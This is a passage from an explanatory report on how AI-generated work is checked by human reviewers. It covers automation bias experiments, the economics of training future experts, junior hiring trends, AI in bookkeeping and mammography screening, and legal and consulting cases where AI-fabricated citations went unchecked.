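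The median time from submission to review also grew, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. A growing backlog could explain the longer waits and the shorter comments. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so these reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation, a decline in attention through repetition, fits the results best. They note that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems approves more often and comments less. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code.

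### Experiments with errors planted in advance

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch. People in such experiments often show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two, and in the other two contained a fault that the test did not catch. The instructions explained that the test covered only basic functions.

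Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that passed the test, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result four or five out of five. A firm therefore cannot reliably find weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent repairing the faults they found, so it doesn't show on its own that more time would have helped.

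A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its test, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the fault. The second group included only six people, so the size of this drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, a reviewer who has just approved a series of good changes is more likely to miss a bad one.

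In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with AI advice. Half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved the estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong advice. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made experts rely more on the AI, and their errors after wrong advice were larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

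This experiment comes closest to the situation of an overloaded reviewer, and it suggests that haste makes errors worse but not necessarily more common. However, the experts were estimating a number with advice in view, which is very different from searching a long change for a fault.

Besides lack of time, the effort of correcting an error can lead reviewers to let it through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did labelling tasks with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. Objecting also takes more work than approving in code review, where a reviewer can usually approve with one click but has to explain an objection, which may start a discussion.

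### Rare errors and failing systems

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people searched for target cases. When only 10% of cases were targets, they missed over half of them in one of the studies, and they missed a smaller share as targets became more common. This differs from the pay problem that Bastani and Cachon studied, because even people who want to find every error can overlook rare ones.

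When an AI improves, the number of errors that reviewers miss can therefore fall by less than the AI's error rate. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 40% to 60%. Missed errors then fall by a quarter, from four to three per 100 outputs, instead of by half. If the firm also doubles its output from 100 to 200 because the AI is better, the total number of missed errors rises from four to six.

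Rare errors are especially troublesome if the AI suddenly gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) told 48 physicians and final-year medical students that an AI classified heart sounds with 96% accuracy. Its actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked about changes.

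Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer. Their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but they often abandoned them. In the last ten recordings they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first. However, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide independently first. Asking reviewers to form their own view first is a reasonable precaution against an agent's blind spots, but a firm should test whether it works for its own staff.

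People do not always defer to AI more than to a colleague. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's answers, a list of which were right and which were wrong, and a mark of five out of ten. The fair mark was either eight or two. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

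When the existing mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the existing one, and 22% further from it if they thought an AI had. When the existing mark was too high, its source made no significant difference. Teachers only partly corrected even the marks they thought came from a colleague, so some of what looks like excessive trust in AI may be a general reluctance to overrule an existing judgement.

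### Harm that may appear later

None of these experiments gave professional reviewers a growing queue of real work and measured what they missed. The studies of firms include real queues, but they measure the consequences mainly through reverts and bug reports, which depend on somebody noticing a fault and acting on it.

Production incidents would be a better measure of serious harm, but neither He et al. nor Chen and Stratton had data on them. Meta has published incident rates for its automated reviews, but only for changes it had already selected as low-risk. Amazon's outages can't replace this missing data because the company links only one of them to an AI tool and none to AI-written code.

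Security flaws can stay hidden until a researcher or an attacker finds them, so counts of reported flaws are not enough to measure the effect of review. Somebody would have to inspect comparable samples of code that had received substantive review, a silent approval or only an automated review.

Maintainability, or how easily developers can understand and change the code later, takes even longer to measure. He and colleagues cite earlier studies, including their own study of open-source projects, which found that code grew more complex after developers adopted AI tools. Complex code can pass every test and cause no incidents for months, but still make later changes slower and riskier. The steepest rise in AI-written code at their company came after November 2025, and their records end in April 2026, so these problems had only a few months to appear.

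## Will there be enough people able to check?

A shortage of capable reviewers could also take years to appear. Many of today's experts learned by doing the routine work that AI now does. A firm that hires fewer novices saves on wages immediately but has fewer people to promote later. People who have never done the work can't easily fill the gap, because checkers need to understand what they check, as Xu and colleagues assume in their model of fallible AI.

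Suppose a firm has 100 experts and 200 juniors. Each year one expert in ten leaves and one junior in 20 becomes an expert, so the number of experts stays at 100. If the firm halves its junior staff, only five juniors become experts each year, and it has 95 experts after one year, about 80 after five and 67 after ten. It could hire experts from competitors, but not if those competitors have cut their junior staff too. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard" for this reason.

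### Why firms may train too few people

Even a firm that foresees the shortage may not train enough people, because the people it trains can leave. Suppose a bank spends $100,000 teaching an analyst skills that are worth $150,000 to any bank. A rival that paid nothing for her training can offer her up to $150,000 more. The first bank must match the offer or lose her, and either way it doesn't recover its $100,000. The economist Gary Becker concluded in 1962 that trainees would have to pay for such general skills themselves by accepting lower wages (recounted in Singh, Ghosh and Dai, *Managing the Human Fallback*, 2026).

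Routine work has been one way to pay for training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano gives the example of law firms, which can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. The associate therefore earns back the cost of her training while she learns. If AI reviews contracts almost for free, clients have little reason to pay those rates.

Garicano and Rayo model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. The novice has no money to pay for training and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so she works for less than the value of what she produces while the firm teaches her gradually. AI makes the simplest work nearly worthless, so a novice is useful only once she can outperform AI. But AI may make fully trained people more productive, which gives the novice more to learn and the firm more to gain from her later years of training.

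The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant e (about 2.72), training remains worthwhile. If it is below e, training gets shorter and may stop.

A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. Assume that the firm keeps everything the trainee produces, and that she can leave at any time and earn the value of what she can then produce. To keep her, the firm has to teach her fast enough that staying is worth the wait. Her output therefore has to grow at the rate r at which she discounts future income. If she finishes after T years with an output of Y a year, she has to start at Y × e^(−rT), and the firm's total gain in today's money is

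T × Y × e^(−rT).

This is largest when T = 1/r, so the firm would like her to start at Y/e. If AI already produces more than that, she has to start at a higher level and the firm gets fewer years of work from her. The table uses a discount rate of 10% a year.

| Yearly output of a fully trained associate | Yearly output of a novice who just outperforms AI | Ratio | Years of training | Firm's gain before hiring and teaching costs |
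|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $100,000 | 3 | 10 | $1.10 million |
| $300,000 | $150,000 | 2 | 6.9 | $1.04 million |
| $300,000 | $250,000 | 1.2 | 1.8 | $0.46 million |
| $600,000 | $250,000 | 2.4 | 8.8 | $2.19 million |

If hiring and teaching an associate costs $500,000, the firm stops training people in the third case. In the fourth, AI also doubles what a trained associate can produce, so training pays better than in the first case even though the ratio is below e. So a ratio above e is enough to keep training worthwhile, but it isn't always necessary.

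Rayo discusses possible remedies in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). Trainees could agree to work for lower pay for some years after they qualify, or governments could offer grants and loans. He prefers that universities teach general principles well enough for graduates to start above the level of AI.

### When firms let skills decline

Firms also have to decide how much practice to give the people they already employ. Singh and colleagues model a worker who is less productive than the AI but has to take over when it fails. Giving her more of the work lowers output now but preserves skills the firm may need later. If nobody can leave, the firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn.

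If workers can leave and firms offer similar pay, people choose employers partly by what they will learn. Firms may then give the most practice to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, because those workers gain the most from extra skill. If workers care little about learning, Becker's argument still holds, and firms invest less in workers' skills than they would if nobody could leave. Competition for workers who care a lot about learning can strengthen the incentive to invest.

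A firm may also knowingly accept a loss of skill. Singh and colleagues cite a model by Caosun and Aral in which a decision-maker who looks ahead still uses AI so heavily that skills decline in the long run, which they call an "augmentation trap". They also cite Siderius and colleagues (2026), who find that the most profitable level of pay for workers who verify AI output can both rise and fall as AI improves. If a firm lowers this pay, these workers have less reason to check carefully.

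AI can raise output at every skill level and still lower the average. Suppose skilled workers complete 100 tasks a month and unskilled workers 50, and half of the staff are skilled, for an average of 75. AI raises these figures to 110 and 70. If half of the staff remain skilled, the average rises to 90. But if so few people practise that only 10% remain skilled, the average falls to 74. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) identifies this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which every group improves but the overall average falls, and derives a condition for it by comparing the immediate gain from AI with the long-run loss of skill.

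### Whether a shortage corrects itself

Friebel and colleagues model an economy in which firms have a fixed number of tasks and juniors learn by doing some of them. In the long run, the ratio of juniors to seniors depends only on how quickly seniors leave and how quickly juniors become seniors. If 10% of seniors leave each year and 5% of juniors become seniors, there must be two juniors for every senior, however productive AI makes either group.

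The ratio of juniors to experts can change sharply in the short run. Suppose the firm with 100 experts and 200 juniors has 400 tasks a day, and each expert does two and each junior one. If AI then makes everyone 50% more productive, the experts can do 300 tasks and the firm needs only 67 juniors for the rest. As experts leave, it hires juniors again. It has about 126 juniors after ten years and eventually settles at 133 juniors and 67 experts, again two to one. Friebel and colleagues call the people who would have started during the hiring freeze a "lost cohort". After a large enough shock, firms cut so many juniors that they later run short of experts, hire too many juniors in response, and may repeat this cycle several times.

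In this example, the firm eventually needs a third fewer experts. If it still needed 100 because there was more AI work to check, the same cut in junior staff would leave it with too few experts within a year.

Ide, who developed the theory of AI in hierarchies with Talamàs, has separately modelled how automation affects the transfer of knowledge between generations. Friebel and colleagues say that his model and Garicano and Rayo's both focus on how much each person learns, while their own also covers how many people firms train. The amount learned and the number trained both matter for tacit skills, because a novice who never gets the job cannot learn these skills from experts, and one who asks AI instead of an expert may learn fewer of them.

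### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements to follow about 65 million workers at 281,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. Only 10,433 firms (3.7%) qualified, but they had about 16% of the jobs. Firms whose staff used AI but that had never advertised such a job counted as non-adopters, which probably makes the estimated effect of adoption too small.

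According to the May 2026 version, junior employment at adopters and other firms followed parallel trends until the end of 2022. Within six quarters, it then fell by about 9% at adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment stayed on its earlier trend. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a similar result when they compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects all of a firm's staff equally. The decline came mainly from adopters hiring fewer juniors, and fewer of their juniors left or lost their jobs than before. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' junior job advertisements.

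Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied occupations instead of adopters. They used payroll records from ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% fewer a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

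The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. In the main analysis, young workers' employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to support their own work, although later usage data gave more mixed results.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

The main challenge to this evidence comes from *Looking for the Ladder*, a paper by two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026). They found that job advertisements for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, just as the US Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates. Almost half of the decline in young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023, when few companies could have reorganized around AI. Advertisements for junior and senior posts also fell roughly in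 parallel.

They also point out that a general hiring freeze looks like a loss of young workers. If an occupation with equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65 hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues age into it.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. But they conceded that once they control for changes at each firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger date the decline at adopters to early 2023 even with similar controls.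 They suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, in which case hiring could recover if those expectations were wrong. They also found no evidence that juniors at adopters respond differently to unexpected interest-rate changes.

Over-hiring during the pandemic explains some of the fall but probably not all of it. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. This relative employment has since fallen 30 points, to 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. The gap also kept widening after interest rates came down.

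A more serious difficulty is that the most exposed occupations employ many graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrinks from 18% to 9%. The smaller figure is right if something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI hurts graduates because it replaces what they learn at university, the control removes part of AI's effect.

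The decline is also smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 percentage points in the payroll records but only two in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources agree closely. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite a study of Denmark by Humlum and Vestergaard that found fewer young workers in exposed occupations but no evidence that AI was the cause.

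Junior hiring has clearly weakened in many US jobs exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible but unproven part of the cause. When a cohort misses out on junior jobs, the future supply of experts suffers whatever the cause, but the cause affects whether hiring will recover. Neither employment study has found a shortage of experts so far.

### What programmers learn when AI helps

Juniors who do get hired may learn less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone had 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

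The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. The largest difference was in debugging, the skill most useful for finding faults in AI-written code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves. AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, although everyone with AI finished both tasks and four of the 26 programmers without it did not.

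Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or verify code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
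| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn, so telling everyone to do so might not have the same effect. The random comparison between the two main groups is stronger evidence, but it covers only one short session with a quiz straight afterwards. Participants were new to the library but not to programming, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which require less thought from the user.

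Experienced people may lose skills too. Singh and colleagues cite a study of doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. When they later worked without it, they found a type of growth that can become cancerous in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%.

### Why there may still be enough checkers

AI may teach people faster than routine work did, and the workers in the customer-support study seemed to learn from their assistant. If one in ten juniors became an expert each year instead of one in 20, the firm in the first example could halve its junior staff and still have 100 experts. In Friebel and colleagues' model, faster learning is the only effect of AI that permanently reduces the number of juniors per senior. If AI teaches this well, people trained with it should perform at least as well without it as earlier cohorts did, and earn promotion sooner. Hosseini and Lichtinger found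 that junior promotions rose only slightly at firms that adopted AI, and Shen and Tamkin's quiz results are evidence against faster learning.

Checking may itself be good training. The online retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied used code review partly to teach. The two people who questioned the AI's code until they understood it had the best quiz scores, but the four who kept asking the AI to fix or verify code had the worst, so checking probably teaches little if the AI does the thinking. If checking trains people, juniors who do a lot of it should get better at finding planted errors without help. If, as Singh and colleagues assume, people learn most from an AI that usually works but sometimes fails, this training would become less effective as errors become rare. The benefits may also be uneven. In the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), people who are good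 at verifying do better work with AI, while weak verifiers delegate too much to it and their work gets worse.

AI may also improve so quickly that firms need fewer expert checkers. The time experts spend on each piece of work would then have to fall faster than the number of experts. In the first example, the firm has 67 experts after ten years. If its output has doubled by then, each piece of work has to take about two-thirds less expert time. The firms that Chen and Stratton studied have not yet seen such a fall in review time per line of code.

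A firm that counts on better AI and turns out to be wrong cannot quickly rebuild its supply of experts. Even if the firm with 67 experts immediately went back to 200 juniors, it would have only about 81 experts five years later.

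## How far the findings hold outside software

Lawyers, accountants and doctors also depend on experienced people to check work, but most of the evidence on how AI changes checking comes from programmers. Programming is unusual in what researchers can measure and in how much effort checking takes.

Researchers can count code reviews from platform records, but a law partner may check a contract by reading it at her desk, which leaves no record. A lack of data on overloaded reviewers in other professions therefore doesn't mean there are none.

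Programmers can run automatic tests in seconds, so an AI agent can correct many of its own mistakes before a colleague sees the code. Lawyers have no such test for whether they have overlooked a better argument.

Many software errors are also easy to reverse. If a check costs $50 and catches an error in 1% of outputs, it is worth doing only when an error costs more than $5,000. A broken web page that engineers restore within minutes may cost less than that, but a missed tumour or a lost court case usually costs far more. A software company can therefore skip some reviews that a hospital cannot.

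Most software companies required review before AI arrived. In jobs with little formal review, such as customer support, experts may be less overloaded, but more errors may go out unchecked.

### Accountants and the AI's confidence scores

For *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) worked with a company whose software uses AI for bookkeeping tasks, such as sorting payments into categories. They analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized firms. They also surveyed 277 accountants, almost all of whom used the software, in November 2024 and March 2025 (blog post, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI*, 2025). The accountants reported their clients, hours and tasks for three consecutive workweeks (Journal of Accountancy, *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*).

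| Measure | Difference associated with AI use |
|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | +55% |
| Billable hours | +21% |
| Share of time spent on data entry | −8.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 hours a week |
| Time taken to close the month's books | −7.5 days |
| Number of categories used to sort transactions | +12% |

These figures compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not, and better-organized accountants may have been quicker to adopt it. Choi and Xie planned an experiment with about 300 accountants partly to address this. In a pilot, people randomly assigned to use AI sorted transactions faster and more accurately.

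Two of the gains are also less impressive than they look. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) points out that the number of different clients did not differ significantly, so AI users may have worked for the same clients in more weeks. More categories make accounts more detailed but not necessarily more correct. Splitting payroll into wages, bonuses and benefits helps a reader only if each payment is in the right category.

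In a survey, accountants who used AI spent more time on quality assurance and on communicating with clients. This partly supports the view that AI shifts work toward checking. But the survey covers how accountants divided their own time, not whether their seniors had more or less to review.

The accounting software attaches a confidence score to its suggestions. A low score works like an escalation, alerting the accountant that the AI's answer may be unreliable. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, reports that experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low, while juniors more often accepted the suggestion anyway. CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie as saying that less experienced accountants may also underuse the AI's suggestions.

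Experienced accountants were also more selective about which tasks they used AI for. Each additional standard deviation of experience was associated with 6% more use of AI for sorting transactions but 3% less for accruals, which record income and costs before money changes hands and require more judgement. Even so, accountants in general tended to follow the AI's suggestions on uncertain transactions, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

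The benefit of a low confidence score depends on how people respond to it. Suppose the AI sorts 1,000 transactions and gets 40 wrong. It marks 100 as uncertain, including 30 of the wrong ones. An accountant who checks only those 100 and catches 80% of the errors among them leaves 16 errors in the books, while one who accepts everything leaves all 40. A firm could therefore send the uncertain transactions to an experienced colleague, who would remove more than half of the errors by checking a tenth of the transactions.

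The confidence scores also have to be accurate. If only 20 of the 40 errors were among the uncertain transactions, the same check would leave 24 errors. Accountants can catch some of these by comparing the books with bank statements, which reveals missing payments and wrong amounts, but a restaurant bill recorded as office supplies would still match the statement. Choi and Xie's results are good evidence that experience affects how people respond to low AI confidence scores, but they do not establish how many errors reached clients.

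### When AI decides how many radiologists read a scan

The evidence from breast-cancer screening is much stronger, because researchers have tested AI in a large randomized trial and followed the patients for two years. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every scan, since one may miss a cancer the other sees. This takes a lot of time from specialists who are in short supply.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual two readings or to screening with AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the first report on the trial. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.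 Radiologists knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at only after examining the scan without the marks.

These figures from the first 40,000 women screened with AI show that it sorted most of the scans with cancer into a small group.

| AI risk score | Radiologists per scan | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
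|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The table leaves out any cancers that the radiologist missed, so it cannot show on its own that one reading is enough for low-risk scans. To find missed cancers, researchers have to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The results below cover all participants. The interval cancer results come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the rest come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

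| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI support, radiologists screening mammograms did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than with standard double reading, with almost no increase in false alarms. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* that, of the cancers found at or between screenings, screening caught 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

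The result for interval cancers is less certain. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. That range stays within the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept, but it doesn't show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. Lund University's announcement of "fewer missed cancer cases" therefore goes further than the evidence. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have harmed the patient, although none of the extra tumours that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue were of the lowest grade.

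### Why the radiologists' load fell

The AI in MASAI replaced a second human check, whereas a coding agent produces new work that nobody has checked yet. The number of scans depended on how many women the programme invited, not on how good the AI was, so the time saved on each scan reduced the total workload. By contrast, the number of code changes tripled at the company that He and colleagues studied.

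The researchers also had good information about where the AI would be wrong. In earlier studies, the same version of the AI had given its highest score to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. This made it reasonable to read low-risk scans fewer times, but not to stop reading them. The researchers could then check the results against biopsies and the regional cancer registry, which did not depend on the AI. If the AI group's detection rate had been as low as three cancers per 1,000 women, they could have stopped the trial.

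In the trial, a radiologist still read every scan and made the final decision. For the roughly 1% of scans with the highest risk, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the AI was obviously wrong, and they recalled only 39%. Only radiologists with more than two years in breast imaging could read a scan alone, and 14 of the 16 had more than five. The trial is therefore weak evidence for letting novices check AI.

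Halving the readings reduces a radiologist's total work by much less than half. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but they estimate that, at 50 scans an hour, the reduction among the first 80,000 women would save one radiologist 4.6 months. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* that reading screening scans takes up only 9% of breast radiologists' working time in Norway. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 4.5% of their working time, or 3.3 person-years nationally. If recalls rose from 3.2% to 5.5% of women, however, that would add about 4.6 person-years of work, more than the AI would save.

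The way a clinic uses the AI also matters. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested replacing the second reader with AI on past scans from two British screening centres. This halved the number of human readings, but when the AI and the radiologist disagreed, two people had to settle the case, a step called arbitration. One centre, which arbitrates only disagreements, needed 142% more arbitrations. The other, which already arbitrated every proposed recall, needed 22% more. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by about 40%.

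Arbitration also removed some of the AI's benefit. The arbitrators overruled it in 93 cases in which it had correctly recommended a recall, and most of these cancers were found only between screenings or at the next one. The arbitrators had some reason to doubt the AI, because it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's position. A final human decision can therefore prevent false alarms but still miss real problems.

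The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that, across studies, sorting scans by risk kept detection steady and reduced recalls by 11%. When AI replaced one reader, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The review attributes the large increases to programmes that recalled a woman whenever either the AI or the radiologist recommended it.

### Who answers for AI work in law and consulting

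Professional rules can make someone responsible for checking AI work without ensuring that she has time to do it. In July 2024, the American Bar Association, which writes model rules that US states adapt, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers remain responsible for their work whatever tool they use. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that staff follow their professional duties. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

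Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants AI to summarize many long contracts may first test it on a smaller set that she has read herself. If those summaries are accurate, she does not necessarily have to read the other contracts. A lawyer who charges by the hour may not bill for the time AI saved her, but she may bill for the time she spends reviewing its draft, which gives her firm a way to recover the cost of checking.

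Courts have since put more pressure on senior lawyers. In *Ayinde* (June 2025), the High Court of England and Wales called on heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical measures against the misuse of AI. It warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had done so.

A US case from May 2025, *Lacey v. State Farm*, shows how a check can fail between two teams. A lawyer used AI to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who used it in the brief without knowing that AI had produced some of the research. About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Nobody at either firm had checked the citations before filing, and the court-appointed official who discovered the problem ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

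At two minutes each, one person could have looked up all 27 citations in under an hour, so the failure does not seem to have come from an expert having too much to read. Each team could assume that the other had checked the citations, and the people who received the outline had no warning that it needed checking. A rule that makes supervisors responsible is more useful if the firm also names the person who must look up the citations and requires authors to say where they used AI.

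In consulting, the best-known failure is a report that Deloitte wrote for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations for about A$440,000. The report reviewed a system for penalizing jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. After the department published it in 2025, Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, found that it cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee, and the corrected report disclosed that the firm had used a version of GPT-4o. The department said that the recommendations had not changed.

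The false references got past the report's authors, Deloitte's review and the department. An outsider caught them because he knew the field well enough to doubt that a book by one of his colleagues existed. This fits the finding from software that familiarity with the material may matter more than rank. But how much time the reviewers had is not public, so the case is not evidence that they were overloaded.

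Both cases involve the kind of error that is easiest to prove, because anyone can check whether a book or court case exists. A weak argument based on real sources may never be noticed. News reports and court rulings also cover only the failures, not the thousands of AI-assisted documents that may have been sound, so they cannot show how often errors occur or whether AI has made professional work worse.

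### What predicts a good outcome

The fields with the best results had a known error rate, a way to test correctness without relying on the AI, and a way to direct human attention to the riskiest work. The table includes Meta's system for routing low-risk code for comparison.

| Field | What is known about errors in advance | Independent test | Routing by risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening in MASAI | Performance on earlier scans | Biopsies and later diagnoses | By AI score | Fewer readings and more cancers found |
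| Low-risk code at Meta | Record of past incidents | Automatic tests and later incidents | By rules and a risk model | Faster review and few incidents among the selected changes |
| Bookkeeping in Choi and Xie's study | Confidence scores | Bank statements, but not for categories | Depends on the accountant | Faster work, but number of escaped errors unknown |
| Law and consulting | Usually little | Source checks, but not for reasoning | Depends on the firm | Documented failures, but no error rates |

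These conditions depend on one another, because a firm cannot direct experts to the riskiest work unless it knows where the AI tends to fail, and it cannot learn that without an independent way to recognize a failure. A law firm could start with the kind of sample the American Bar Association suggests. If about 300 randomly chosen contract summaries contained no errors, that would be good evidence that the AI gets fewer than 1% wrong, but only for similar contracts and the same version of the AI. The MASAI researchers planned to store their scans so they could test later versions on them.

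Four examples are too few to prove that these conditions cause good results, and the fields differ in many other ways. Breast screening, for example, involves a narrow question with a clear answer, while a consultant's client may never learn whether the advice was right.

The largest gap is in law and consulting, where there seem to be no firm-level studies comparable to those by Chen and Stratton or He and colleagues. Such a study would have to measure how many hours partners spend reviewing AI-assisted work and how many errors they miss. Choi and Xie have data from inside accounting firms, but their published results do not show whether juniors' mistakes add to seniors' work. Even the MASAI trial relied on one reading centre and one AI system. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could rely too much on the AI once they believe it is safe. MASAI recruited women for only 20 months,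 so it could not show whether that happens over many years.
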